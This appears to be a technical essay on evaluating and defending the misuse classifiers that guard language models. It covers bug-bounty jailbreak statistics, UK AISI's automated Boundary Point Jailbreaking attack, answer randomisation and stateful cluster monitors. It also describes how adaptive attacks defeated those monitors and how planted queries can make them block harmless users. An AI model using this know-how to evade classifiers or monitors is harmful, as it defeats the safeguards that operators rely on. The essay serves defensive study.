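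The requirement for detail matters because an attack that gets past a classifier can also ruin the answer. The researchers tried two attacks of the kind that had worked on the previous generation of classifiers and measured how well Claude Opus 4 could still answer graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because someone could probably design an attack that does less damage.

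The discovery times are hard to compare because some are averages over all the high-risk vulnerabilities and others cover only the attacks that answered every question. Participants reported the times themselves, and the figures leave out everyone who tried and failed. In the final campaign, the one successful attacker reported 30 hours, which is closer to what a skilled attacker might need. All the participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours, which is closer to the amount of work an operator would have to pay for to find one vulnerability.

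Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got all eight answers from the two-stage cascade. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using substantial effort and automated tools.

### How much a count of 13 or 2 can prove

In its web account of the new systems, Anthropic says that the exchange classifier "cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half". The rate per thousand queries fell by about that much, but a count of two is too small to show that the system was better.

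If vulnerabilities turn up at random at a fixed rate per query, the number found in a campaign follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how much such counts vary by luck. A campaign that would find seven on average will occasionally find only two. The 95% range contains the rates for which the observed count would not be very surprising. For a count of 2, the long-run average could be from 0.24 to 7.2, and dividing by 226 thousand queries gives 0.001 to 0.032 per thousand. For a count of 13, the average could be from 6.9 to 22.2, which gives 0.010 to 0.032 per thousand. The range for the last generation lies almost entirely inside the range for the exchange classifier.

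Two ranges can overlap even when there is a real difference, so it helps to compare the counts directly. The two campaigns together found 15 vulnerabilities, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries. If the two systems had been equally easy to break, there would have been about a 25% chance of finding two or fewer of the 15 in the exchange classifier. The same calculation gives 11% for the two-stage cascade and 15% for the final system, each compared with the previous generation.

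Combining the three newer systems makes the evidence somewhat stronger. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and luck alone would produce a result at least that favourable 4–5% of the time. So the newer designs are probably harder to break than the last generation, but the counts can't show which of the three is best.

The true ranges are wider than those in the table, because queries aren't independent trials. In the final campaign, participants sent about 114 queries an hour, so many of the queries were presumably automated or slight variations on one idea. Someone who finds one trick may also find a similar one.

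The campaigns differed in other ways. The last-generation system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final one guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the last two campaigns, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. The samples should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, while the lower rewards for partial attacks may have led fewer people to report them.

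Finding no successes in n queries also puts an upper limit on the likely success rate. If each query succeeds with probability p, the chance of no success in n queries is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when np is about 3, so the success rate could still be about 3/n. If the operator of the spam filter sends it 3,000 new spam messages and it catches them all, it could still be missing one in a thousand.

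In 198,000 queries against the final system, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. That result is consistent with a rate of up to 0.015 such jailbreaks per thousand queries, but the previous generation's rate was only about 0.006 per thousand (four in 695,000). A system no better than the previous generation would have had a 32% chance of producing none in the final campaign. To show that the rate is below 0.005 per thousand, Anthropic would have needed about 600,000 queries without such a jailbreak.

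These limits apply only to attackers like those in the test. Those attackers sent the two-stage cascade 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that made it answer everything, but the experts outside the programme found some.

### Universal jailbreaks from yes/no answers

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. The paper describes an automated attack whose only feedback was whether the classifier blocked each input. The attack produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that checks requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. UK AISI withheld the code, the jailbreaks and some details of the method.

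| Target | Queries | Cost of queries | Average score on new harmful questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | About $330 | 25.5%, or 68% with some extra prompting |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | 800,000 | About $210 | 75.6% |

The scores measure how many specific technical details the answers contained. UK AISI had not used any of the questions in the search, so the jailbreaks worked on more than the requests they were developed on. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty programme's standard for a universal jailbreak, and that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had succeeded against its classifiers in this setting. OpenAI confirmed that it knew of no earlier automated attack that had succeeded against its classifier without starting from human-written jailbreaks.

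The low cost is slightly misleading because it covers the queries but not the labour, which included months of research and development by UK AISI. A researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with UK AISI's help. UK AISI also notes that Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled people with smaller query budgets. The attack dealt only with the classifiers. The researchers used a basic human-written jailbreak to stop the main model from refusing, which they found much easier.

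A bigger caveat is that UK AISI used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. Repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on an ordinary account. If the classifier flagged half of the 660,000 queries and the operator closed each account after 100 flags, the attack would need about 3,300 accounts.

The automated attack was cheaper than human attackers but used queries less efficiently. It sent nearly as many as all the participants in the last-generation campaign combined, who found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities. An operator can do little about an attack costing only $330, but it can make hundreds of thousands of queries hard to send unnoticed. UK AISI recommends monitoring for patterns across traffic, which a later section covers, and doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed measures against this particular attack.

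### Which of these attacks mapped the boundary

Anthropic's participants and UK AISI evaded classifiers without mapping them, that is, without learning to predict their verdicts on new inputs.

| Case | What outsiders could see | Mapped the classifier? | Evaded it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proofpoint, 2019 | Scores | Yes, for one internal score | Yes by that score, though Proofpoint disputes the effect on delivery |
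| Kaspersky | Predictions, and the part of the product on the user's computer | Yes, with a surrogate | Yes, with most of the altered files |
| Anthropic's demo and bounty campaigns | Refusals and answers | No | Yes, though rarely |
| UK AISI, 2026 | Yes/no answers | No | Yes, for two deployed classifiers |

In the Proofpoint and Kaspersky cases, the researchers first built a copy of the classifier and used it to prepare the evasion. UK AISI's attack needed no copy. Its jailbreaks work on many harmful questions, but they can't be used to learn whether the classifier would block a biologist's question about toxins. The attack's success therefore isn't evidence that outsiders can reproduce the boundary of Anthropic's classifiers. Yao and colleagues, who tried to copy other commercial guardrails, didn't show this either.

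### Why fixed test sets make a classifier look safer

When Sharma and colleagues tested the 2025 system with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. A fixed test is quick to repeat and useful for comparing two versions of a classifier. But the 4.4% is an average over prompts the testers thought of. 440 prompts still worked, and an attacker who found one of them would keep using it and drop those that failed.

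An adaptive attacker also changes the prompts after seeing what the classifier does. For example, the spam filter catches 80 of its 100 test messages. Suppose 50 of those 80 contain "free" and "prize", 20 contain "prize" and "click", and 10 contain all three words. Spammers then discover that adding "meeting" lowers a message's score by 2. The first two kinds now score 3 and 2 and get through, while the third scores 4 and is still caught. The filter catches only 10 of the 100 revised messages. If the operator reran the original test, the filter would still catch 80%.

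Developers can also fit a system to its test without meaning to. Cunningham and colleagues compared combinations of classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks by people. They excluded anyone whose attacks had been used in training. But for each combination they chose the weights that gave the lowest attack success rate on those same exchanges, so the results are probably a little too good. They warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to this kind of overfitting, and recommend regular tests by people.

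A test of the classifier alone can miss faults elsewhere in the system. During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could work as jailbreaks. If a bug keeps some requests from reaching the classifier, the classifier's score on a test set won't reveal the bug, but someone attacking the complete system might find it by accident.

Tests with people are not perfectly realistic either. In the public demo, participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate suspicious users and update them. On the other hand, a week-long contest with a $20,000 top prize doesn't attract the months of work by a specialist team that produced UK AISI's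 result.

### Where the laboratories stand in December 2026

Deployed classifiers have made universal jailbreaks much harder to find, but skilled teams still find them. UK AISI reports that it has jailbroken every model it has tested, although some safeguards now take more time and expertise to break. It gives no separate result for Anthropic's final system with the probe, so its success against Constitutional Classifiers doesn't show how well that system would resist attack.

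Anthropic has dealt with the remaining risk partly by blocking more. It gave Fable 5 a wide safety margin so that it could release the model both safely and quickly, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The suspension that followed involved a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when the model returned in July, its new classifier blocked that technique "in over 99% of cases". This result covers a known technique and has the same weakness as any fixed test. Even so, if one attempt in 100 succeeds and the attempts are independent, someone who tries that technique 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

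By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he argued that the risk of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as explaining that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

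Johnson's article conflates this pause on general release with a delay of at least six weeks that Amodei announced in the same essay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) makes clear that the delay applies to training the next model. That delay is provisionally set to end in January, while the end of the pause depends on the classifiers getting better.

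Amodei did not specify whether the classifiers were missing too many attacks, blocking too many harmless requests, or both. Anthropic could presumably have released the new models with a very wide safety margin, as it did with Fable 5 in June. It delayed some launches instead, which suggests that it no longer considered a wider margin an acceptable substitute for a better classifier.

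## Limiting what each answer reveals

An operator can slow down attempts to copy the classifier by giving less information in each response. Some ways of doing this barely affect users, but others leave people guessing why a request failed, or let a harmful answer through before anyone acts on it.

### Hiding or rounding the score

Withholding the classifier's score is the least disruptive measure, since most chatbot users don't need it. Developers who want to set their own threshold do need a score, so an operator might offer them a rounded one instead.

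Rounding scores gives little protection unless it is coarse. The four-word spam filter, in the version that reports probabilities, gives about 0.018 for an empty message and 0.119 for "free". An outsider who sees these rounded to 0.02 and 0.12 would calculate the weight of "free" as 1.90 instead of 2. In the 2016 experiments on recovering models from exact scores, rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack. Even with rounding to two or three places, it did far better than an attack that saw only labels. Reporting only three bands (low, medium and high) would reveal at most 1.6 bits per answer, far less than the ten or so in a Proofpoint score.

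Even when a classifier's score is completely hidden, anyone who can send enough queries can still learn its boundary. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) describes copying a linear classifier with 64 features from yes/no answers alone. This took 900 queries, which cost nine cents at the price Amazon charged for predictions.

### The same refusal for every block

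The next measure is to return the same refusal whether the classifier or the main model refused. In the WildGuard experiment described earlier, the classifier blocked about 29 of every 100 disguised requests, and the model refused about 39 more. If the sender can tell the refusals apart, each response reveals about 0.87 bits of information about the classifier's verdict, compared with about 0.20 bits if all 68 refusals look the same.

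Database designers have used the same method. Diffix, a commercial product that answers statistical questions about a database, adds noise to the results and suppresses any result that covers too few people. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) points out that returning a zero for a suppressed result gives an attacker less information than an error message, because the noise can also produce a zero.

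A guardrail classifier's refusals look the same as the main model's only if the wording, the delay before the refusal, the error code and the point at which the answer stops all match. Even then, an attacker who first gets the main model to stop refusing, as UK AISI did, knows that any remaining refusal comes from the classifier.

Stock refusal messages are less helpful to users because they leave out the explanation or safer alternative that a model could include in its own refusal. Developers also lose the signal their software uses to switch to another model, so switching works only if the operator handles it.

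### Leaving out the reason

An operator can also withhold the category of a blocked request, which Claude's classifier refusals include. If there were eight equally common categories, naming one would add three bits of information to each refusal and none to the answers that get through. An attacker would already have much of that information, because they usually know the subject of their request.

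A reason more specific than the category can help people evade the classifier. If the spam filter gave "prize offer" as its reason, a spammer would know which words to change first. Leaving out such details probably loses less than leaving out the category, which lets a biologist work out that verified access might solve the problem.

### Acting later

Delaying verdicts slows down any search in which each query depends on the last answer, although each verdict still reveals just as much. Copying the 20-feature filter takes about 200 answers, which come from 20 ten-step searches. An outsider can run these searches at the same time, so if each verdict arrived a day late, copying the filter would take ten days. Someone who sends a fixed batch of prompts and trains a surrogate on the verdicts would wait only one day.

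A chatbot can't hold back an answer for a day, so in practice a delay means delivering the answer and acting against the account afterwards. That is acceptable when a mail service lets through a few extra spam messages, but not when a chatbot gives out instructions for a chemical weapon.

Silent logging withholds even the yes/no answer, to keep attackers from finding the boundary. Suppose the spam filter blocks messages that score 4 or more and secretly logs those that score 3. An outsider can find the boundary at 4 but gets no sign of the one at 3. In the invented results from the first section, 40 harmless messages score 3, and their senders wouldn't learn that they had been logged. If the operator later closed an account because of the log, neither a harmless sender nor an attacker could tell which message was to blame.

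An operator can combine the two by blocking whatever is too dangerous to deliver and silently logging a band of lower scores.

### Random answers near the boundary

Differential privacy protects people whose records are in a database by adding enough random noise to each published result that nobody can tell from it whether a particular person's record was included. *BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) adapted the idea to protect a decision boundary.

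One defence randomises the classifier's answer only for inputs within a distance Δ of the boundary, because extraction attacks concentrate their queries there and most ordinary queries fall elsewhere. To test whether an input is that close, the defence moves each feature in turn up and down by Δ and reruns the classifier to check whether the verdict changes. With 20 features, this takes up to 40 extra runs.

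Take any two inputs in this zone. Let y1 and y2 be their true verdicts, and A(y1) and A(y2) the answers that the sender sees. The defence satisfies ε-boundary differential privacy if

e^−ε ≤ Pr[y1 = y2 | A(y1), A(y2)] / Pr[y1 ≠ y2 | A(y1), A(y2)] ≤ e^ε

So even after seeing both answers, the sender has almost no idea whether the two inputs are on the same side of the boundary. With ε at 0.01, the odds can't move beyond 1.01 to 1 in either direction. To achieve this, the defence gives the true verdict with probability

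p = 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

and the opposite verdict otherwise. At ε = 0.01, p is about 0.535, so roughly 46% of the answers in the zone are wrong. At 0.64, the weakest setting they tested, about 22% are.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on classifiers that label mushrooms poisonous or edible and on classifiers that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The simulated attacker knew the type of model and could send up to 20,000 queries. With features scaled from −1 to 1, ε at 0.01 and Δ at 1/8, the defense lowered the copies' fidelity in the zone by up to 12 percentage points. Flipping answers at random everywhere protected the zone less well, since copies with the same overall fidelity matched 5 to 7 percentage points more of the verdicts there.

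That protection made three of the four classifiers give wrong answers to somewhat less than 20% of queries, and the fourth had a higher error rate. The defence flips just under half the answers in the zone, so a 20% error rate would mean that about two in five queries were in the zone.

The defence also helped less with more complex models. *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, by Zheng, Ye and colleagues, extended the tests to classifiers with more than two labels. For the two neural networks among them, fidelity fell by only 5 to 6 points. In another case, an attacker needed 15,000 queries to raise a copy's fidelity from 90% to 97%. The defence cancelled that gain and made 11% of the answers wrong, but the attacker's copy still agreed with the original about 90% of the time.

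None of these studies tested the method on a guardrail, where it has a more basic problem because it can let through messages that would otherwise be blocked. If the operator of the spam filter randomised the verdict on every message that scores from 3 to 5, a "free prize" message, which scores 5, would get through 46% of the time. The operator could avoid this by only changing verdicts from allowed to blocked, but then an outsider could be certain that any message that gets through is on the allowed side.

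The guarantee also covers only two answers at a time, and small shifts in the odds add up over thousands of answers. It assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the boundary beforehand, which isn't true of someone who has read the operator's rules or downloaded a similar guard model. The noise itself shows where the zone is, because similar inputs get different answers there. A spammer who only wants to get a message through can keep changing it until the answers settle on "allowed".

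### How many repeats cancel the noise

If the classifier draws new noise for every query, an outsider can send the same input many times and take the majority verdict. Suppose each answer is wrong independently with probability β, which must be below one half. To keep the chance of a wrong majority down to α, this many repeats are enough:

2 / (1 − 2β)² × ln(1/α)

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) uses a formula of this kind to protect auditors from a company that falsifies some of its answers. The same calculation applies to an attacker. With β at 0.3 and α at 1%, the formula gives 12.5 × 4.605, which rounds up to 58 repeats. This overestimates the number needed, and an exact calculation shows that 31 are enough.

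A 1% error rate is too high for copying the 20-feature filter, because about two of the 200 answers would be wrong, and one early mistake can send a binary search in the wrong direction. To be 95% sure that all 200 are right, the outsider needs to lower α to 0.05/200, or 0.025%. The table shows how many queries this takes at different noise levels.

| Chance that an answer is wrong | Repeats for a 1% error | Repeats to get all 200 right | Total queries |
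| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| 10% | 15 | 26 | 5,200 |
| 30% | 58 | 104 | 20,800 |
| 40% | 231 | 415 | 83,000 |
| 46.5% (ε = 0.01) | about 1,840 | about 3,320 | about 664,000 |

The number of queries in the last row is about the number UK AISI sent to Anthropic's classifiers. At that row's noise level, the verdicts an honest user gets are little better than chance.

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* proves that anyone who can copy a classifier from noiseless answers can also copy it from noisy ones, using more queries, as long as every answer is more likely to be right than wrong by some fixed margin. In the experiment with the 64-feature classifier, flipping 40% of the answers raised the number of queries from 900 to 36,546, and the cost from nine cents to $3.65. The attack needed only about 40 times as many queries, compared with more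 than 200 times for simple voting, because it used a method designed for noisy answers. An answer that is wrong 40% of the time carries about 0.029 bits of information, so no method could be expected to need much less than 34 times as many queries.

The proof would not apply if the operator made the classifier answer some inputs wrongly at least half the time, but users would then do just as well to ignore its answers on those inputs.

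### Noise that stays the same

An attacker gains nothing by repeating an input if it always gets the same noisy answer. Zheng and colleagues' design stores each randomised answer and reuses it. *RAPPOR* (2014), a method for collecting statistics from people without learning their individual answers, works similarly and calls the stored answer a "permanent randomized response". Diffix computes the noise from the text of the query and a secret value, so the same text always produces the same noise without Diffix having to store anything.

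The boundary defence is much weaker if it doesn't store its answers. Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) show in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* that averaging repeated answers removes noise of a constant strength. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, reports a newer extraction attack that defeats the version of the defence that doesn't store answers. Yan and colleagues propose adding more noise as a user's queries reveal more about the model, but this requires the operator to track what each user has learned.

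Fixed noise can still be averaged out, because a slightly different input gets new noise. *Diffix Elm* (2022), which describes a simplified version of the product, says that repeating a query doesn't help an attacker. But an attacker can average the answers to differently worded queries with the same true result, and in one example about 25 are enough to recover an exact count with 99% confidence. Gadotti and colleagues used equivalent queries to attack the original product. They inferred a private attribute for at least 93% of the people in four datasets, with 93.3% to 97.1% accuracy, using a median of 304 queries per person. A version of the attack limited to 32 queries per person was still 91.7% accurate but covered only 55.4% of people.

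Language gives an attacker an endless supply of rewordings, and adding a comma may be enough to draw new noise. But two equivalent database queries have exactly the same true result, while a paraphrase can fall on the other side of a classifier's boundary. Ajarra and Basu's method of voting over similar inputs allows for this. If noise flips a verdict with probability p, and a similar input has a different true verdict with probability ρ, an individual vote is wrong with probability at most

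β = p + ρ − pρ

With 30% noise and 10% of paraphrases on the other side of the line, β is 0.37, and the attacker needs 137 paraphrases instead of 58 repeats. With 20% on the other side, the attacker needs 640. If more than about 29% of paraphrases are on the other side, β exceeds one half and the formula no longer guarantees anything.

Paraphrases of the same request get different answers most often near the boundary, so fixed noise gives the most protection there. It hides the boundary's fine detail but not its general shape, so it would hardly hinder an outsider who wants to know which subjects an operator blocks.

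### Wrongly blocked users and outside auditors

These measures can hurt honest users more than attackers. An attacker can send 58 copies of a request and count the verdicts, but a biologist sends a question once, gets a vague refusal and concludes that the subject is forbidden. Because the refusal gives no reason, she doesn't know whether to reword the question, apply for verified access or complain.

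Auditors can't measure the classifier's false positives if its refusals look like the main model's, and silent logging hides its mistakes from them completely.

Noise is easier for auditors to deal with if the operator publishes how often it flips answers. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 different harmless chemistry questions near the boundary, the operator flips 30% of those verdicts, and 42% of the questions come back blocked. The auditor can estimate the true rate as (0.42 − 0.30) / (1 − 2 × 0.30), or 30%. The flips increase the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to nearly 8, so the auditor needs about seven times as many questions for the same precision.

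An appeal channel can help individual users without giving attackers quick feedback. The outcome of an appeal reveals something about where the operator draws the line, but an attacker would struggle to collect hundreds of answers through a process that takes days and requires an identified account. Appeals also give the operator real examples of false positives, which it can use to correct the classifier. They don't help people who never learn that the classifier flagged them.

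Operators could give auditors separate access that shows the classifier's verdicts, and perhaps its scores, under a contract and with a limit on queries. Operators have already made exceptions for verified life scientists and for UK AISI's testers. But the operator would decide who gets access, and an auditor's account, if stolen, would be ideal for probing the classifier. The operator could also show auditors a more lenient classifier than the one the public gets, so auditors should use an ordinary account to check a sample of the verdicts.

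Ajarra and Basu propose audit queries that show whether a model treats groups of people differently but reveal little else. The auditor submits data on one person from each of two groups, and the company returns only the difference between the two decisions. For a loan model that approves (1) or rejects (0), the result is 1, 0 or −1. A zero doesn't reveal whether the model approved both applicants or rejected both.

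The researchers tested this on public datasets about reoffending, credit and school performance. For a linear model on the reoffending data, the error in their estimate of unfairness rose only from 0.019 to 0.021 when the company falsified answers with 40% probability. They also prove that finding a small set of these queries that would identify the model from a list of candidates is NP-complete. This is a worst-case result, so a particular classifier could still be easy to copy.

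An operator could adapt the method to a guardrail, for example to check whether it blocks harmless questions more often in Swahili than in English. But if each answer gave the difference between the verdicts on a pair of questions, one in each language, it would reveal almost as much as the verdicts themselves. If the classifier blocks 10% of the questions in each language, two separate verdicts carry 0.94 bits and their difference carries 0.86, because any difference other than zero reveals both verdicts. The operator would protect the boundary better by returning only the total difference across several hundred pairs and refusing any batch that differs from an earlier one by a single pair.

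## Detecting probing across queries and accounts

Hiding scores and adding noise reduce what each answer reveals, but an outsider can compensate by sending more queries. Those queries are usually related, so an operator who compares them may notice the search for the boundary before it succeeds.

### Classifiers with a memory

A stateless classifier judges each query alone, and a stateful one also takes earlier queries into account. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, define the two formally. If x_t is the query at step t, and 1 means "reject", a stateless classifier C computes

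C(x_t) ∈ {0, 1}

while a stateful classifier C_s computes

C_s(x_t, S_{t−1}) ∈ {0, 1}, and then S_t = U(S_{t−1}, x_t)

The state S is whatever the operator has kept from earlier queries. It starts empty, and the rule U updates it after every query.

Suppose the operator adds a rule to the spam filter. Once the filter has flagged three messages containing the same phone number in a day, it rejects every further message with that number. A spammer tries three versions of a "free prize" advertisement, and the filter flags them all. The fourth version adds the word "meeting" and scores only 3, low enough to pass the original filter, but the new rule rejects it. The rule also rejects a message from a customer who quotes the number to ask whether the offer is genuine.

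### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers first developed this idea for image classifiers. *PRADA* (2018) describes a detector that looks for extraction attacks by measuring how far each new image from a client is from the nearest earlier one with the same label. In ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Extraction attacks produce spikes because the attacker generates images at controlled distances from one another. The detector started testing after 100 queries and caught most attacks within 120 to 550, with few or no false alarms. But an attacker who knew the test could pass it by sending three to ten times as many extra queries, and could avoid it altogether by using enough accounts.

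In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) tried to detect attackers who query a classifier repeatedly to find an altered image that it will misclassify. Their detector stores each account's recent images as short lists of numbers and calculates the average distance from a new image to the 50 closest stored ones. If that distance is too small, the operator closes the account. They set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary images. One standard attack always succeeded eventually, but it took about 14,700 queries and set off the detector 288 times, so the attacker would have needed 288 accounts to get one altered image past the classifier. The best attack they designed against their own detector still needed 97 accounts.

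In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) argued that closing accounts isn't enough, because an attacker can continue from another account with everything learned so far. Their system compares images across all accounts and rejects each suspicious query. It converts every image into a set of one-way hashes, short codes that nobody can easily turn back into the image, and looks for earlier images that share many of them. It detected most attacks within two to six queries. Attackers who kept going after detection never succeeded, because the system rejected nearly all their queries. According to Sabolić and colleagues, an adaptive attack published in 2023 later broke both this system and the one by Chen and colleagues.

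Any detector of this kind needs a threshold for how similar queries must be before it flags them. A looser threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of these systems.

### Why meaning is harder to compare than pixels

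An attacker who wants an altered photograph to look unchanged has to keep nearly all its pixels the same, so the queries resemble one another whatever the search method. A text request can be completely reworded and still ask for the same thing. For example, "claim your free prize" and "you've won a gift at no cost" share no words but mean nearly the same thing. Requests with very different meanings can also look alike, as "how do I make a bomb" and "how do I make a cake" differ by only one word.

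Monitors for text therefore compare embeddings, which are meant to be close together for texts with similar meanings. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. But lists from a general-purpose embedding model may reflect topic and style as much as what the person wants, and the model can misplace a text just as a classifier can mislabel one.

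A group of similar questions to a chatbot is weak evidence of an attack. Two harmless users rarely send an image classifier nearly the same photograph, but thousands of students may ask a chatbot the same homework question in one evening. A person or a model therefore has to read the group and judge whether it is an attack.

### The online cluster monitor

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built such a monitor for language models, mainly to catch attackers who split a harmful computer-security task across many accounts so that each conversation looks innocent. They cite a real campaign against thirty targets in which attackers split their work with Claude this way. Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

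The monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. An ordinary stateless monitor gives the request, along with the conversation so far, a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. A model computes an embedding of the conversation.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of every existing cluster. The request joins the most similar cluster and shifts its centre slightly, or opens a new cluster if none is similar enough.
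4. The cluster stores its suspicious conversations, without duplicates and with the highest scores first. The system escalates the request if its own score is high or if the cluster has gathered enough suspicion from other sessions.
5. A language model reads the request next to the most suspicious conversations in the cluster. It decides whether they form part of one attack, giving more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one.

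In the fourth step, the system adds up the highest scores in the cluster. Suppose it refuses a single request only at 0.8 or above, and escalates a cluster for review when its top three scores total at least 1.5 (invented values). Conversations that score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 would each get through alone, but their total of 1.6 would trigger the review.

Clustering keeps the amount of computation manageable. With a million stored conversations in 5,000 clusters, the system makes 5,000 comparisons per request instead of a million. Few requests reach the fifth step, so about 99% of requests are processed with almost no extra delay.

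### How many attacks it catches

Brown and colleagues mixed 50 split-up attacks into harmless traffic, mostly from coding assistants, and repeated the test with five different samples of that traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation as a false positive if it contained a refusal.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor with state | Monitor without state |
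| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 81–87% of attacks caught, 2.4–3.1% false positives | 75% caught, 2.7% false positives |
| 100 | 65.8% caught, 1.47% false positives | 55% caught, 1.47% false positives |
| 100, looser setting | 85% caught, 4.3% false positives | 85% caught, 9.0% false positives |

Keeping state helped in every comparison, though the 11-point gap in the middle row is only about five of the 50 attacks. The stateful monitor did worse when there was more harmless traffic to search through, and its advantage over the stateless monitor narrowed.

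Real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. Suppose there is one attack per 10,000 conversations and the rates in the middle row still hold. A million conversations then contain 100 attacks, and the monitor catches about 66 of them. It also raises false alarms on 1.47% of the other 999,900 conversations, or about 14,700, so only one alarm in 224 is real. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need about 1,230 hours to check them all.

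The stateless monitor would raise as many false alarms and catch 55 attacks, so state adds 11 attacks per million conversations. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.007%, less than a two-hundredth of the measured rate. (The example treats each attack as one conversation. In the experiment, an attack consisted of several, which gave the monitor several chances to catch it.)

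An operator who closed accounts based on these alarms would mostly punish harmless users. The alarms are more useful for choosing which conversations to examine with a slower, more accurate method. A better judge might lower the false-positive rate. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small general-purpose model from 2025, as the judge and gave it a deliberately strict policy, which they warn can block legitimate security work.

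They also had six people attack the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. The monitor split some attacks between neighbouring clusters, and it raised false alarms because it kept doubtful examples in memory too long. The researchers revised the design to reduce both problems. To their surprise, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. People developing a jailbreak reused versions of it after switching accounts, and the monitor flagged their requests more often as related attempts accumulated.

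### Against automated searches

That last finding is the most relevant to probing, because a search for a gap in a classifier produces many similar requests and many flags, while each part of a split-up task is meant to look harmless. UK AISI recommended monitoring across traffic after its own automated search got past two deployed classifiers.

Sabolić and colleagues tested a version of the cluster monitor against such searches. A query joined a cluster if its cosine similarity was 0.6 or more. Once a cluster reached five queries, a second language model judged whether the group was harmful. If it found that it was, the system rejected every later query that joined the cluster. The attackers saw only yes/no answers and tried to get 35 harmful requests past the classifier.

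| Automated attack | Success without state | Success with state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking, UK AISI's method | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR, in which a language model revises the prompt | 80% | 9% |

The attacks failed because their queries fell into a few clusters. Once the system had blocked those clusters, it answered every query with "rejected", which gave the searches no further information.

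These effects are large, but the test favoured the defence because the runs that measured success contained no harmless traffic. The second model therefore judged clusters made up entirely of attack queries, whereas on a busy service the same clusters could also contain ordinary questions. The sample was also small. With only 35 requests, a result of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

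When the researchers adapted the two attacks to the monitor, their success rates rose to 97–100%. The low figures in the table therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the monitor or don't adapt to it. An operator should have its own monitor tested by people who know the design, since published papers already describe it.

The defence also blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, ten times the stateless classifier's 0.35%. Both systems used general-purpose models with instructions, and the traffic came from public chat collections, so a purpose-built classifier on a real service might do better. But some of the increase comes from blocking whole clusters of similar queries. If an attacker's queries resemble a common chemistry question, blocking that cluster also blocks students who ask it.

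An attacker can cause this deliberately. In one test, 250 hostile queries, 0.1% of the traffic, raised the false-positive rate by a further 5.2 percentage points. If an operator let clusters block people automatically, attackers could shut down whole topics for everyone else.

Brown and colleagues' original monitor carries less of this risk because it makes a new decision on each escalated request instead of permanently blocking the cluster. An operator could also let blocks expire, or use a suspicious cluster only to lower the threshold for queries that join it. Either change would probably spare some harmless users but also give a patient attacker more useful answers.

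### When nobody can link the accounts

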